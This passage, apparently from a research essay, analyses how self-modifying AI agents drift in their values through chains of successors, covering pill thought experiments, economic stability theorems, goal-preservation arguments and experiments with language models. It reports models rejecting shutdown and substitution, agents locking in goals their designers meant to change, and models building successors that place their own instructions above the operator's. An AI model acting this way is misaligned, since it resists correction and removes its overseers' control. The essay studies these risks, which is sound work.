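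Breaking the change into small steps also makes this agent easier to move. If each pill took away 10% and paid $10 million, the Gandhi with K = 190 would stop at 40%, because with a larger step he weighs more of the harm before his values change. A limit on step length slows an agent's movement away from the centre when the standard is fixed, but in the pill model it can remove the only point at which the agent would have refused.

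The two kinds of drift also differ in whether the agent can return. McKelvey's theorem guarantees a path back from every option. With K = 190, Gandhi would refuse at every stage an offer to restore 1% of his reluctance for $1 million. All the arrows in his approval graph point towards less reluctance, so the graph has no cycles, but this does not protect him from drift.

### Committing in advance

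Alexander proposes that the original Gandhi bind his later selves before he takes the first pill. He could swear an oath to stop after five. If he doesn't trust the oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a *Schelling fence*. Five is arbitrary, but it becomes a real boundary once Gandhi commits to it.

The fence can work with a small stake. In the model with K = 190, suppose the original wants to stop at 26%. Even if the Gandhi at 26% could choose exactly where to stop next, he would gain only about 1.3 by his own values, so possessions he values at slightly more than $1.3 million would hold him. Without the fence, the chain would take the original from an outcome he values at 13.2 to one he values at −90.

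This works because the pills leave Gandhi's attachment to his possessions intact. An oath is weaker if the pills make him more willing to break promises as well as to murder. The friend must also be outside his control, since Gandhi at 95% already wants to set up a new fence at 90%. A self-modifying agent would need a similar arrangement, such as a separate system that keeps the original values and can block a replacement. If the agent could rewrite that system, any successor that no longer wanted the fence could remove it.

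A more basic difficulty is deciding which changes to forbid. Stuart Armstrong's *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013) describes a man who makes himself more altruistic in stages and arrives at conclusions that seem absurd. The discussion under it concerns coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. One commenter, moridinamael, suggests keeping the first version of the man and asking it to approve each revision. Another, nigerweiss, suggests that the AI should predict every later change that a first change would lead to, and refuse the first if the original person would object to the result.

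But nigerweiss also concedes that a deeply racist person would never accept a version of his values that had lost its racism through better information and fewer biases. Lukas Gloor makes a stronger objection in the same discussion. The original person may be wrong about what his own values imply, so he shouldn't be able to veto a conclusion before going through the arguments for it.

That objection is strong when a change comes from learning something, but weak in Gandhi's case, because the pills give him no arguments or information. A real modification could change an agent partly through learning and partly in the way the pills do. The later self would approve in either case, so its approval doesn't help to tell the two apart.

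As a compromise, nigerweiss proposes allowing only two or three revisions at first. Suppose the Gandhi with K = 190 may make only three purchases, each of as many pills as he likes. He goes to 26%, then 36%, then 41%, an outcome the original still values at about 9. With no limit on the number of purchases, he would reach 100% on the twelfth. The cap allows some change without requiring anyone to identify which changes are mistakes, but it would also stop a useful series of corrections.

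### Foreseeing the successors' values

An agent that can't bind its successors might still predict what they will do. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2012) study this problem for societies in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*. In their model, each decision can change who makes the next one. For example, a club that admits new members gives them a say in later admissions.

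In one example, an elite rules an absolute monarchy. It would prefer a constitutional monarchy, and it likes democracy least. But a constitutional monarchy would give power to the middle class, which prefers democracy. A sufficiently patient elite therefore keeps the absolute monarchy, although it would welcome a constitutional monarchy that lasted.

The model assumes that people are patient enough to care mainly about where the process ends. It also assumes that there is no loop of arrangements in which those in power at each one prefer the next, and that those in power under any one arrangement don't have cyclic preferences among the arrangements they prefer to it. Acemoglu and his co-authors prove that the process settles under these conditions, and they give a procedure for finding where. An arrangement is stable if those in power under it don't prefer any other stable arrangement.

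The procedure also applies to a self-replacing agent if we treat each design as a group in power. A design with a consistent ranking automatically meets the condition about its own preferences. The condition about loops then requires the approval graph to have no cycles, and the graph for the Gandhi with K = 190 has none.

Working backwards from the last pill gives his endpoint. A Gandhi who has lost between 69% and 99% of his reluctance would rather lose all of it than stay where he is, so he goes to 100%. At 68% he would rather stay, so he refuses the next pill. From 59% to 67%, he knows that continuing will take him to 68%, and he prefers that to staying where he is. At 58% he prefers to stop. The same reasoning gives further stopping points at 52%, 46% and 35%. Every Gandhi below 35% would rather end there than stay where he is, so the original takes 35 pills.

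At 35%, Gandhi would gain about 0.12 from one more pill if he could stop after it. He refuses because the next few outcomes are unstable, so the pill would lead to 46%, which he likes very slightly less than 35%. Alexander describes the same reasoning in someone who wants to stop playing a computer game at midnight. Playing ten more minutes always seems better than stopping, but not if breaking the midnight rule probably means playing all night.

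By his original values, the endpoint at 35% is worth about 11.7, close to the 13.2 he could get with a perfect fence. Foresight therefore gets him most of what a commitment would, without anyone to enforce it. The chain can also still stop early after a wrong prediction. If the Gandhi at 35% wrongly expected his successor to stop at 40% and took the next pill, the chain would go only to 46%, provided the later Gandhis predicted correctly.

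However, the result requires a lot of an agent. In the economists' model, people keep their preferences while power moves between them. An agent's earlier designs disappear, so each must care what its successors do after it is gone. It must also predict the values of successors that may be more capable. *Schelling Shifts* argues that this is difficult because the agent has to work out how changing a value affects its willingness to change that value again, and then how a smarter version would reason about it. The effect may not appear for many rounds. If the approval graph contains a cycle, the theorem doesn't apply.

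### When improvements can't run in a circle

Another economist, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, asks when such cycles are impossible in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013). Economists usually judge a policy by people's preferences, which is awkward if the policy changes those preferences. In von Weizsäcker's simplest model, a person's tastes depend on what they consumed in the previous period. He defines an *improvement sequence* as a series of baskets of goods in which a person used to one basket prefers the next. With designs in place of baskets, an improvement sequence is a replacement path under a changing standard.

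Von Weizsäcker calls preferences *adaptive* if someone who prefers y to x while used to x still prefers y after getting used to y. For example, someone with adaptive preferences who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. Adaptive preferences rule out two designs that would each hand over to the other, but they don't rule out longer cycles. Von Weizsäcker shows this with a three-way case that has the same rankings as the loop in which A hands over to B, B to C and C to A, and each design approves of the step that produced it.

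Ruling out such loops takes further assumptions, as von Weizsäcker also stresses in a chapter of his 2024 book, *Improvement sequences*. The 2013 version of the theorem has three besides adaptiveness:

- Preferences are continuous, so small changes in the options or in the person's tastes don't reverse a strict preference.
- More of every good is better, whatever the person's tastes.
- For two goods, curves that join equally good baskets under different tastes either coincide or cross only once. With more than two goods, an additional condition guarantees that a two-step improvement from x to z can also pass through some mixture of x and z.

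Under these assumptions, no improvement sequence returns to its start. The full proof is long, but von Weizsäcker gives a short one for a special case. Suppose satisfaction can be compared across different tastes, and people get the most satisfaction from any basket once they are used to it. Each step gives the person more satisfaction under their old tastes, and getting used to the new basket can only increase it. Satisfaction therefore rises along the whole path, so the person can't return to the start.

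He also proves a converse. Suppose there are no circular sequences, and that a person with a given budget always settles on the same basket, whatever tastes they began with. Then a fixed function, which he calls a *quasi-utility function*, ranks all the baskets, and an improvement sequence leads from x to y exactly when y ranks higher. Preferences must then be adaptive. The summary of his article *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014) combines the two results, stating that improvement sequences are free of cycles if and only if preferences are adaptive. His chapter on continuous time proves the absence of cycles for a special case, which he calls smoothly adaptive preferences.

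Suppose a person used to either A or B would refuse to jump to the other. If small steps that the person approves lead from A to B, but none lead back, von Weizsäcker suggests that B is in a certain sense the better option. This would let economists speak of progress even though tastes change along the way.

The Gandhi example makes that conclusion hard to accept as a general rule. His preferences are adaptive, because any Gandhi who approves of taking more pills approves even more strongly after taking them. With K = 190, approved steps lead from every level of reluctance to every lower level and never back. By von Weizsäcker's test, the Gandhi with no reluctance to murder therefore ranks highest. He values his own situation at 100, while the original Gandhi values it at −90.

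The disagreement is about what von Weizsäcker calls the improvement axiom. It holds that people prefer an improvement sequence to staying where they are, even though they know their preferences will change, as long as they don't expect to go round in a circle. He considers this a weak assumption that fits everyday behaviour. It seems reasonable for food, music or a move to Paris, where few people mind acquiring new tastes. But the original Gandhi, if he foresaw all hundred pills and couldn't stop partway, would refuse the first one. The elite in Acemoglu and his co-authors' model would also break the axiom, by refusing a reform because of what it leads to. An agent whose values concern the world, and not just its own satisfaction, has the same reason to refuse.

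The theorem's other assumptions fit some features of agents better than others. Continuity fails for features that a program either has or lacks. When options are separate, an agent can loop, as it does among A, B and C. The assumption that more of every good is better requires features that every possible successor wants more of. Memory might be one, but a successor could drop a criterion that its predecessor cared about.

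The assumption of a single long-run outcome is the most restrictive for an agent, because it rules out endpoints that depend on the starting point. The Gandhi with K = 210 violates it. He stops at 38% if he starts with all his reluctance, but he would accept every remaining pill if an accident took away 62% of it. Von Weizsäcker acknowledges that starting tastes can matter in this way, and expects that consumers would then very likely settle on a basket that is best only among nearby options.

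### How common is drift?

Both the pill model and the theorems assume a rule for how values change, but nobody has established such a rule for actual AI systems. One reply to *Schelling Shifts* argues that the problem is minor because almost any AI would want to avoid value drift. But the original Gandhi wants to avoid it too, and he drifts only because he judges each pill separately. Wanting to keep its values helps an agent that can see where the steps lead or can bind its successors. Another reply questions whether all drift is bad, since an agent may change one value to make it consistent with the others.

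*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that most evidence on harmful changes begins after an update has entered the system. Such evidence leaves out which candidates were available and how the system ranked them. Studies of attacks and of harmful lessons from experience show that self-modifying systems can go wrong, but they don't show how often a system drifts when nobody is trying to corrupt it, which the survey treats as an open question. Answering it would require a record of both rejected and accepted offers, the same information needed to draw an approval graph.

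In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents started with different stated values, such as openness or conservation, and tried to improve themselves on a programming benchmark. Their values stayed fixed in some runs, while in others the agents could edit them every round and carry the changes forward. Openness had the highest average score and conservation the lowest in both cases, but the gap between the highest and lowest of the six averages was three times as large when the values were fixed.

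On a preliminary reading, the revised statements became longer and more specific to the task. That would fit the task's demands gradually replacing an agent's original values. But the comparison measured performance, and agents with different values can reach similar scores.

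## Does the chain come to rest, and where?

If every successor judges as the original agent did, and every available design loses to another available design, the chain stops only when the offers stop. If each successor judges by its own values, the chain can also stop at a self-endorsing design, which is one that approves none of the replacements on offer.

This can happen even if self-endorsing designs are rare. Suppose there are n designs, every approved move has a fixed positive chance of coming next, and a path of approved moves leads from every design to a self-endorsing one. Then there is some p > 0 such that, from any design, the chain has a probability of at least p of stopping within n moves. The probability that it is still going after kn moves is at most (1 − p)^k, which approaches zero as k grows, so the chain eventually stops with probability 1.

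The chain may never stop if it can enter a group of designs with no path out, such as the loop of A, B and C. It may also run for ever if there are infinitely many designs, for example if each approves a successor with slightly more memory. So whether the chain comes to rest depends on whether agents have a reason to become self-endorsing.

### Why an agent might keep its goal

Omohundro argues that almost all systems will protect their utility functions from modification. An agent that wants paperclips would refuse to be replaced by a successor that wants something else, because it judges the successor by paperclips and the successor would make fewer of them. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him a murderer in one step for the same reason. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He also allows for exceptional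 systems that will want to modify their utility functions.

Everitt and colleagues turned the argument into theorems. In their model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the utility function or policy (a rule for choosing actions) that the agent will use at the next step. The agent adds up the utility of all future steps, discounting each step by a further factor γ, which is less than 1.

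Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that assigns 1 to everything. For illustration, suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent would earn 0.5 per move if it kept trying to win and 0.1 if it stopped. The table shows how three kinds of agent would value the two options, counting from the move after the change.

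| Agent | Policy it assumes for later moves | Utility function it applies to them | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Either | The later one | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The later one | The present one | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal, because the new goal gives it a utility of 1 at every step and no course of action can be worth more. The ignorant agent is indifferent, since it doesn't realise that the change would affect how it plays, and might ruin itself by accident. Only the realistic agent refuses. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of a modification and judges the future by its current utility function.

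Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by that function. Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. The new theorem shows that all optimal policies make only harmless changes, even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

The theorem leaves open whether the agent stops replacing itself. Even after its goal stops changing, the agent may go on adopting faster code that behaves in the same way.

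### Where the theorem doesn't reach

The theorem assumes that the agent judges each modification by its current values and knows what the modification would do. The Gandhi who takes one small pill at a time meets only the first requirement, because he doesn't anticipate the later pills.

It also assumes that what the agent observes doesn't depend on its internal design. This fails if others can read the agent's code and respond to it. Suppose an agent that wants only paperclips expects to make 100. A supplier offers it enough metal for 300 objects if it first becomes an agent that wants equal numbers of paperclips and staples. The agent foresees all the effects and approves the change, because its present goal favors 150 paperclips over 100. Afterwards it would refuse to change back, because it now wants the staples too.

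A comment under Anna Salamon's *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* lists further exceptions from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. An agent might have a goal about which goals to have, such as becoming compassionate, or it might find that storing its present goal takes too many resources. In the same discussion, Salamon imagines a mind that cares only about mapping one branch of mathematics. It might build researchers who enjoy mathematics in general, because researchers who care only about that branch would need more supervision. Each of these agents is self-endorsing only until it is offered a replacement it prefers.

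Everitt and colleagues also point out that a realistic agent can settle too early. If its designers intend its utility function to change as it learns, the agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn, because its present function gives it no reason to want a different one. The chain then stops after one step. The agent keeps whatever goal it had when it became able to take that step, so gaining the ability a month earlier or later could leave it with a different permanent goal.

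### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Omohundro's argument is meant to work for any final goal, so it can appeal only to means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

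Suppose an agent's goal is to translate a book by Friday, and on Wednesday it deletes the goal. Until then it did everything the translation required. After that it does nothing, but it no longer has the goal, so it never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time.

An obvious reply is that the agent made its mistake on Wednesday, when it decided to delete the goal. It still had the goal then and could foresee that the book would go untranslated, so it knowingly gave up something that success required. Southan and colleagues answer that means-rationality doesn't forbid an agent from setting itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when the failure comes. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, but deny that dropping it is irrational.

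The dispute depends on what it means to have a goal. If the agent ranks whole futures by whether the book gets translated, as a realistic agent would, then deletion leads to a lower-ranked future and the agent has a reason to refuse. If having a goal means only that the agent pursues it for as long as it has it, deletion breaks no rule. The reply seems right about the first kind of agent, which is the kind Omohundro had in mind. But it assumes that the agent evaluates the future this way, and an agent could be good at finding means to its ends without doing so.

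This matters less for replacement chains than it might seem, because an agent approves a candidate only if it judges it *better*, and being permitted to drop a goal is no reason to drop it. But a candidate can differ from the agent in several ways at once. Suppose one is 2% faster at all the agent's other work but lacks the translation goal. An agent that gives no weight to losing the goal will approve the candidate for its speed, and so will an ignorant agent. Over many such replacements, either one could lose all its original goals without ever having had a reason to give one up.

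There is also a statistical case for goal preservation. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow finds that a superintelligent agent with randomly drawn desires is "somewhat more likely" not to want them changed. He distinguishes this from wanting to retain them, since an agent that dies neither retains its desires nor changes them. His finding is much weaker than a claim about almost all systems. Keeping a goal intact through a chain of many steps would require a much stronger tendency.

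### Stability doesn't select the goal

Even if every goal-maximiser preserves its goal, that doesn't determine which goal it will be. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky 2016) defines its title term as a property that can take several values and for which, other things being equal, an AI with any one value chooses only successors with the same value. The standard example is the utility function, since Gandhi and a paperclip maximiser would each keep their own.

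Yudkowsky contrasts such properties with faults that self-improvement should repair without special effort. An AI that can't beat a human at poker, has trouble with general relativity, or believes that 51 is prime will probably correct these faults as its general ability grows. An AI that wants paperclips instead of human flourishing won't correct that goal, because by its own standard nothing is wrong.

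He thinks the same may hold for properties other than goals. One is the agent's *prior*, the probabilities it starts from before it sees any evidence. An agent that reasons by updating a prior will want its successors to have the same prior, or an updated version of it. So if the prior makes the agent vulnerable to people who promise enormous rewards at tiny probabilities, it may remain vulnerable even as it gains knowledge and ability.

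Another is the agent's *decision theory*, its rule for choosing between actions. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action with the best effects. An agent that follows it may have a reason to adopt a different rule, for example if others can predict its choices and treat it accordingly. Writers on the subject call the resulting design "son of CDT". Yudkowsky says that both this design and updateless decision theory seem to be stable. Under updateless decision theory, a rival rule, an agent follows the policy that it would have chosen in advance. An agent that starts with CDT would therefore switch to son of CDT and stay there, while an agent that starts with the updateless theory would keep it.

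In the approval graph, a degree of freedom of this kind creates groups of designs that no arrow leads out of. Paperclip maximisers, for example, approve only other paperclip maximisers as replacements, however much else about the design changes. But many agents might start outside all of these groups, with values they wouldn't keep, and which group they enter then depends on the path they take.

### Two places to stop

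Suppose that A hands over to B, B to C and C to A, each judging by its own values. Add two self-endorsing designs, M and N. A approves both B and M, B approves both C and N, and C approves only A. Each design's ranking can be consistent. For example, A's could be B, M, A, C, N from best to worst.

Suppose also that whenever a design approves two moves, each is equally likely to come next. Let a be the probability that a chain starting at A ends at M. Half the time it goes straight to M, and otherwise it goes to B, so a = 1/2 + b/2, where b is the same probability for a chain starting at B. From B, the chain ends at N half the time and otherwise goes through C to A, so b = a/2. Solving the two equations gives a = 2/3 and b = 1/3.

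| Start | Moves it approves | Chance of ending at M | Chance of ending at N | Average number of replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, M | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2.33 |
| B | C, N | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2.67 |
| C | A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3.33 |

The chain is certain to stop, usually quickly. A chain at A goes round the loop and back to A only a quarter of the time, so fewer than one in a thousand would complete five rounds. Where it stops is much less predictable. Design A approves B as an improvement, but two times out of three that step leads to N, which A ranks last.

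These odds depend on the offers as much as on the designs. If the agent's search found B nine times as often as M, a chain starting at A would end at M only about 18% of the time instead of 67%, even though no design's values had changed. Someone who controlled the offers could decide the outcome. From A, offering M ends the chain at M, and offering B and then N ends it at N. From B, offering N ends it at N, and offering C, then A, then M ends it at M. The controller could also keep the agent circling by never offering M or N.

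An observer who studied only finished agents would miss all of this, because M and N would each defend its goal as firmly as if it had always held it.

### Is the resting place coherent?

The example can test the familiar claim that self-modification leads to coherence. Let M be an agent that maximises speed and N one that maximises accuracy, both realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense. Then every chain ends in a utility maximiser, so a prediction of coherence would always be correct. But predicting what the final agent would maximise requires knowing where the chain began and which offers would be made. Whether the starting agent had a determinate goal is a separate question.

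The prediction succeeds only because M and N happen to be coherent, and self-endorsing designs needn't be. Suppose a design P has the circular preferences of the traveller among Memphis, New York and Chicago, but ranks itself above every other design. It will keep travelling in circles and refuse every repair. If C approves both A and P, again with equal chances, a chain starting at A ends at M with probability 4/7, at N with probability 2/7 and at P with probability 1/7. Coherent designs needn't be self-endorsing either, since A, B and C all have consistent rankings and none of them is self-endorsing.

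So the claim needs the further premise that incoherent agents want to reform. Grace guesses that in practice they often do, but she says it isn't clear that a genuinely incoherent creature should want this by its own standards. She adds that the pressure can come from outside the agent, since its makers may prefer coherent designs or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. These pressures could remove P even though P approves of itself. They would also affect which coherent agent is left, since a maker who cares about speed has a reason to choose M over N.

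One of Grace's examples shows how the method of repair can matter. An assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $2 more to add morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It has approved every step, but the user now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the original $5 one.

Any consistent value for the mornings would stop the waste. A program that kept its first judgment, that they were worth more than $2, would stay with the $7 membership. One that compromised on $1.50 would refuse the upgrade and stay with the $5 membership. Grace therefore says that where a creature ends up depends on what sort of things its preferences are, how it detects problems and how it resolves them. Its preferences might be, for instance, pairwise comparisons, rules that link situations to actions, or feelings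 combined with prohibitions.

Knowing that the final agent is coherent may also be of little help in predicting its behaviour. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, Grace discusses the researcher Rohin Shah's point that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because some utility function ranks that history above all others. Even a creature that twitches on the ground might want exactly those twitches. Grace replies that the creature's actual preferences are what matter. She compares two parked cars, one with a contented couple inside and one with a couple who can't agree where to go. The cars behave alike for now, but the second couple will probably settle their quarrel and drive off. Her reply seems right, but it only helps us predict that the second car will move, not where it will go.

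It is also not known how strong the pressure toward coherence is, so a chain could run out of offers long before it reached a coherent design. Grace notes that hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans coherent, but also that well-designed computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans about as long.

### Other kinds of resting place

Salamon questions whether a mind that settles must become a utility maximiser. Her "VNM-agent" is named after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it maximised expected utility. Her VNM-agent must also keep the same utility function for ever. She suspects that the VNM-agent is one of several simple patterns that a mind could adopt and then get better at following. She argues that theorems favouring it rely on idealisations, like the frictionless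 planes in physics problems. The theorems leave out, for example, what an agent might gain by adopting ethics that potential friends want it to follow.

Her tentative example is an economy, which has no fixed utility function because influence passes between people with different aims. It also violates independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Suppose a flood becomes possible, and the people who fear it most spend money preparing for it. If the flood never comes, they have less left to spend, so the economy produces a different mix of goods than if there had been no risk. Independence requires that the possibility of a flood not change what the economy favours when no flood comes. Yet economies persist and become more capable over time.

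One commenter objects that anyone who wants more of some things and less of others has a good reason to avoid being exploited. He wouldn't pay for a taxi from New York to San Francisco and then another back, even though he doesn't know his own utility function. His argument supports removing loops but leaves open what replaces them. Another commenter expects a single elegant successor to the VNM theory, not a set of equally good alternatives. Salamon answers that eyes, sonar and a sense of smell serve some of the same purposes, and none has displaced the others.

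Steven Byrnes, also in the discussion, thinks that many desires that aren't about the future could survive reflection, such as wanting to follow norms or to be helpful. An agent judges a plan to modify itself by the preferences it has when it makes the plan, so a plan to stop caring about something it values scores badly. If he is right, the chain has even more possible stopping points than there are goals a maximiser could have.

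Salamon doesn't claim to have shown that other stable patterns exist. She knows of no mathematics that explains how an economy protects itself against thieves and invaders. But she also knows of none that explains how a VNM-agent would keep new goals from taking over parts of its processor. A design that approves no replacement could still change in ways it never approved.

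## What do language models do when offered a replacement?

Experiments can help answer whether a real system would keep its present design, and language models are the easiest systems to test. A developer can change how a chat model behaves by rewriting its *system prompt*, the instructions it receives before a conversation starts. Researchers can give a model one description of itself, offer it others and record which it chooses.

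### Rating a change of identity

Raymond Douglas, Jan Kulveit and colleagues tested this in *The Artificial Self* (2026). Their first experiment used 15 models and seven system prompts, each describing the model differently. One prompt identified the model with its weights, the numbers that training produces, and another with its character, the pattern of behaviour that persists across conversations. The other five were controls: a paraphrase of the weights prompt, a version of it with contradictions added, a set of rules, a description of the model as a member of a research project, and a plain professional role.

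The experimenters told each model that its identity might be switched and asked it to rate all seven prompts from −2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive). The prompts came in random order under neutral labels, and the model had to give its reasons before its ratings.

Excluding each model's rating of the prompt it already had, the weights prompt averaged +0.59, and its paraphrase and the character prompt each averaged +0.58. The professional role averaged near zero, the research project −0.81, the rules −0.96 and the contradictory prompt −1.72. The weights prompt and its paraphrase scored almost the same, which suggests that the models were responding to content rather than wording.

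The second experiment offered 13 models six coherent identities: the model's weights, its character, the current conversation, all the running copies taken together, the model family across its versions, and the model combined with its tools, memory and social setting. A seventh, minimal prompt gave only the model's name and that it was an AI assistant. Models that held one of the six identities made it their top choice in 75 to 96% of trials. Models that held the minimal prompt preferred to switch to another identity 84% of the time. Of the 13 models, 11 liked the character identity best.

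Douglas and colleagues also measured what drove the ratings. The general appeal of the offered identity explained between 22 and 55% of the variation, depending on the model, and the identity the model already held explained between 15 and 55%, mostly because models favoured the one they had. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 Max had strong preferences whichever prompt they were given, while Grok 4.1 and o3 were the most influenced by the prompt.

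### The ratings as an approval graph

We can use Douglas and colleagues' ratings to draw an approval graph, although they didn't trace replacement paths themselves. An arrow runs from one identity to another if a model that holds the first rates the second higher. For most models, the minimal prompt has several arrows leading out, while the six coherent identities have few or none.

Most paths in this graph would have a single step. Suppose a model holds the minimal prompt and would prefer either the family identity or the character identity to it. The order of offers then decides the endpoint. If the model is offered character first, it takes it and keeps it, but if it is offered family first, it takes that and will probably turn down character afterwards, even though it would have picked character from a full list.

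Rubinstein and Salant's chooser shows this kind of order dependence when it adds a bonus to the option it already holds. Suppose a model's rating of an identity is the sum of the identity's general appeal, a shift that depends on which identity the model holds and is the same for all seven, and a bonus if the identity is the one held. The shift doesn't affect which identity rates higher, so the model behaves like that chooser, and its path can't form a loop.

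Apart from chance, a loop would have to come from preferences that depend on the model's current identity, such as a preference for the family identity that only models with the weights identity have. These preferences explained 5 to 18% of the variation, which allows some scope for loops, but much less than if each identity had unrelated preferences. The experiment couldn't have found a loop under a fixed standard, because a model that rates all the options on one scale has a consistent ranking in that trial.

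The six coherent identities are also only approximately self-endorsing. If every round of offers were an independent trial, a model would take an average of 25 rounds to leave an identity it keeps 96% of the time, and four to leave one it keeps 75% of the time. A long enough chain would leave both, though it would spend more time at the first. But part of the variation is between models. GPT-5.2 never kept the identity of all running copies, so that identity isn't an endpoint for that model.

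In another set of prompts, Douglas and colleagues varied how much of an agent the model was supposed to be, in four levels from a mere mechanism to a person. Most models rated the alternatives about 0.8 points lower, on a five-point scale, for each level away from their own. A benefit worth one point would therefore be enough to move such a model one level, but not three at once. After that move, the same benefit would be enough to move it to the next level, as with Gandhi's pills. This remains a prediction, because the experiment offered no such benefits.

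### Contradictory identities

The contradictory prompt appeared next to the version without contradictions, which made its faults easy to see, so its low score is only weak evidence that models would repair an incoherent design. A follow-up experiment therefore used contradictory versions of all six identities and never showed one together with its original. Five models each rated twelve different menus, and every menu mixed coherent and contradictory identities.

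Every coherent identity still had a higher average rating than its contradictory version, but models were far more tolerant of contradictions in the prompt they held. Models that held a contradictory identity gave it the highest average rating on the menu in 36 of the 48 combinations of identity and menu, and the second highest in the other 12.

The models differed widely around these averages. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 put their own identity first in every combination, while GPT-5.2 and two versions of Claude Opus did so less often. GPT-4o rarely mentioned the contradictions. Grok 4.3 criticised them in other prompts but described its own prompt as consistent. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions in its own prompt, but sometimes argued that they reflected real uncertainty, or that it could disregard them because someone had planted them as a test.

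In the approval graph, few arrows lead into the contradictory identities and, for some models, none lead out. An agent that starts with a coherent identity would therefore seldom reach a contradictory one, but might never leave if it started there. Such an agent partly resembles the traveller with circular preferences who ranks itself above every other design, but a contradictory self-description needn't produce circular choices, and the follow-up didn't test for them. The stronger models were less attached to contradictory prompts, which suggests that such endpoints may become rarer, although five models are too few to establish a trend.

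### Choosing a successor

Training changes a model more deeply than a system prompt, which is easy to reverse. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) used training to change what "I" refers to in five open-weight models. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues to identify with its weights, the current running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues described what the model was and when it would cease to exist, but didn't include any wish to survive.

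In one test, a maintainer proposed to shut the model down and give its work to a substitute. The untrained models approved an identical substitute 47% of the time and an unrelated one 58% of the time. Models trained to identify with their preferences approved the identical substitute 84% of the time and the unrelated one 13%. Models trained to identify with their weights, family or goal showed a similar pattern. Those trained to identify with the running process rejected nearly all substitutes, since the process would end whichever substitute took over.

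In another test, models were asked to accept changes to one attribute at a time, such as a new goal that would not affect performance. Hao and Ho report that training made models 8 to 52 percentage points more likely to refuse to lose whatever they identified with. The size of this effect is doubtful, because their appendix gives different figures. For example, they report an increase of 24 points for preferences, but in the appendix the untrained models already refused to have their preferences replaced in 92 to 100% of answers.

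In both sets of figures, models trained to identify with their family became more willing, on average, to accept a new goal or new preferences. So a strong attachment to one attribute might make a replacement path longer. Every successor could belong to the same family while the goals changed completely along the path.

Hao and Ho then had the models configure a more capable successor. In the first scenario, the model could train the successor as its own continuation, make it follow the operator, or make it put instructions from the model and its backup above the operator's. In the second, the successor's training data contained equal shares of examples of six self-conceptions, and the model could raise one share to half of the total. The table gives averages over the five models.

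| The model identifies with | Makes the successor its continuation | Makes it follow the operator | Raises the share of its own self-conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (untrained) | 4% | 96% | |
| Weights | 11% | 85% | 77% |
| Running process | 10% | 86% | 69% |
| Family | 48% | 43% | 88% |
| Goal | 44% | 46% | 77% |
| Preferences | 43% | 41% | 67% |

Even rates this high wouldn't keep a self-conception in place for long. If raising its share always worked, and each successor chose at the same rates as its predecessor, the family self-conception would pass through five generations without a break about half the time, and the goal self-conception about a quarter of the time. A self-conception could survive a break, since a model that leaves the shares equal may still produce a successor like itself.

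Hao and Ho interpret these choices as a model's attempt to continue itself, but a third scenario casts some doubt on this. The model had to decide whether its successor would keep the attribute the model identified with. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose to keep it in at least 94% of answers. But when three of the five models configured a successor for an unrelated system, the trained versions made much the same choices. That looks more like a general preference for keeping things as they are than concern for a model's own survival. Such a preference could still slow a replacement chain.

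All of these choices were answers to hypothetical questions, and such answers depend heavily on the text about AI in a model's training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch and asked them thousands of questions about how an AI would act, including whether it would design its successor to serve the developers' goals or its own. On the main part of the question set, a model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs, which made up about 1% of the training text, reduced this to 9%. These rates cover many topics besides successors, but they suggest that an approval graph based on stated choices could change a great deal with the training data.

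### Chains that models ran themselves

The experiments described so far stop after one choice. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) had six models from 2024 and 2025 repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts. Every run began with an empty prompt. At each step, the model drafted a new version, tried it in test conversations, and either adopted it or declared that no further change would help. In some runs the model had no assigned goal. In others it was asked to make itself happier, or to make itself better in whatever sense it chose. Each model had nine runs, for a total of 54, and a run was normally limited to 20 versions.

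| Model | Runs the model ended itself | Average final version | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 2.8 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 3.0 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 12.6 | 18% |
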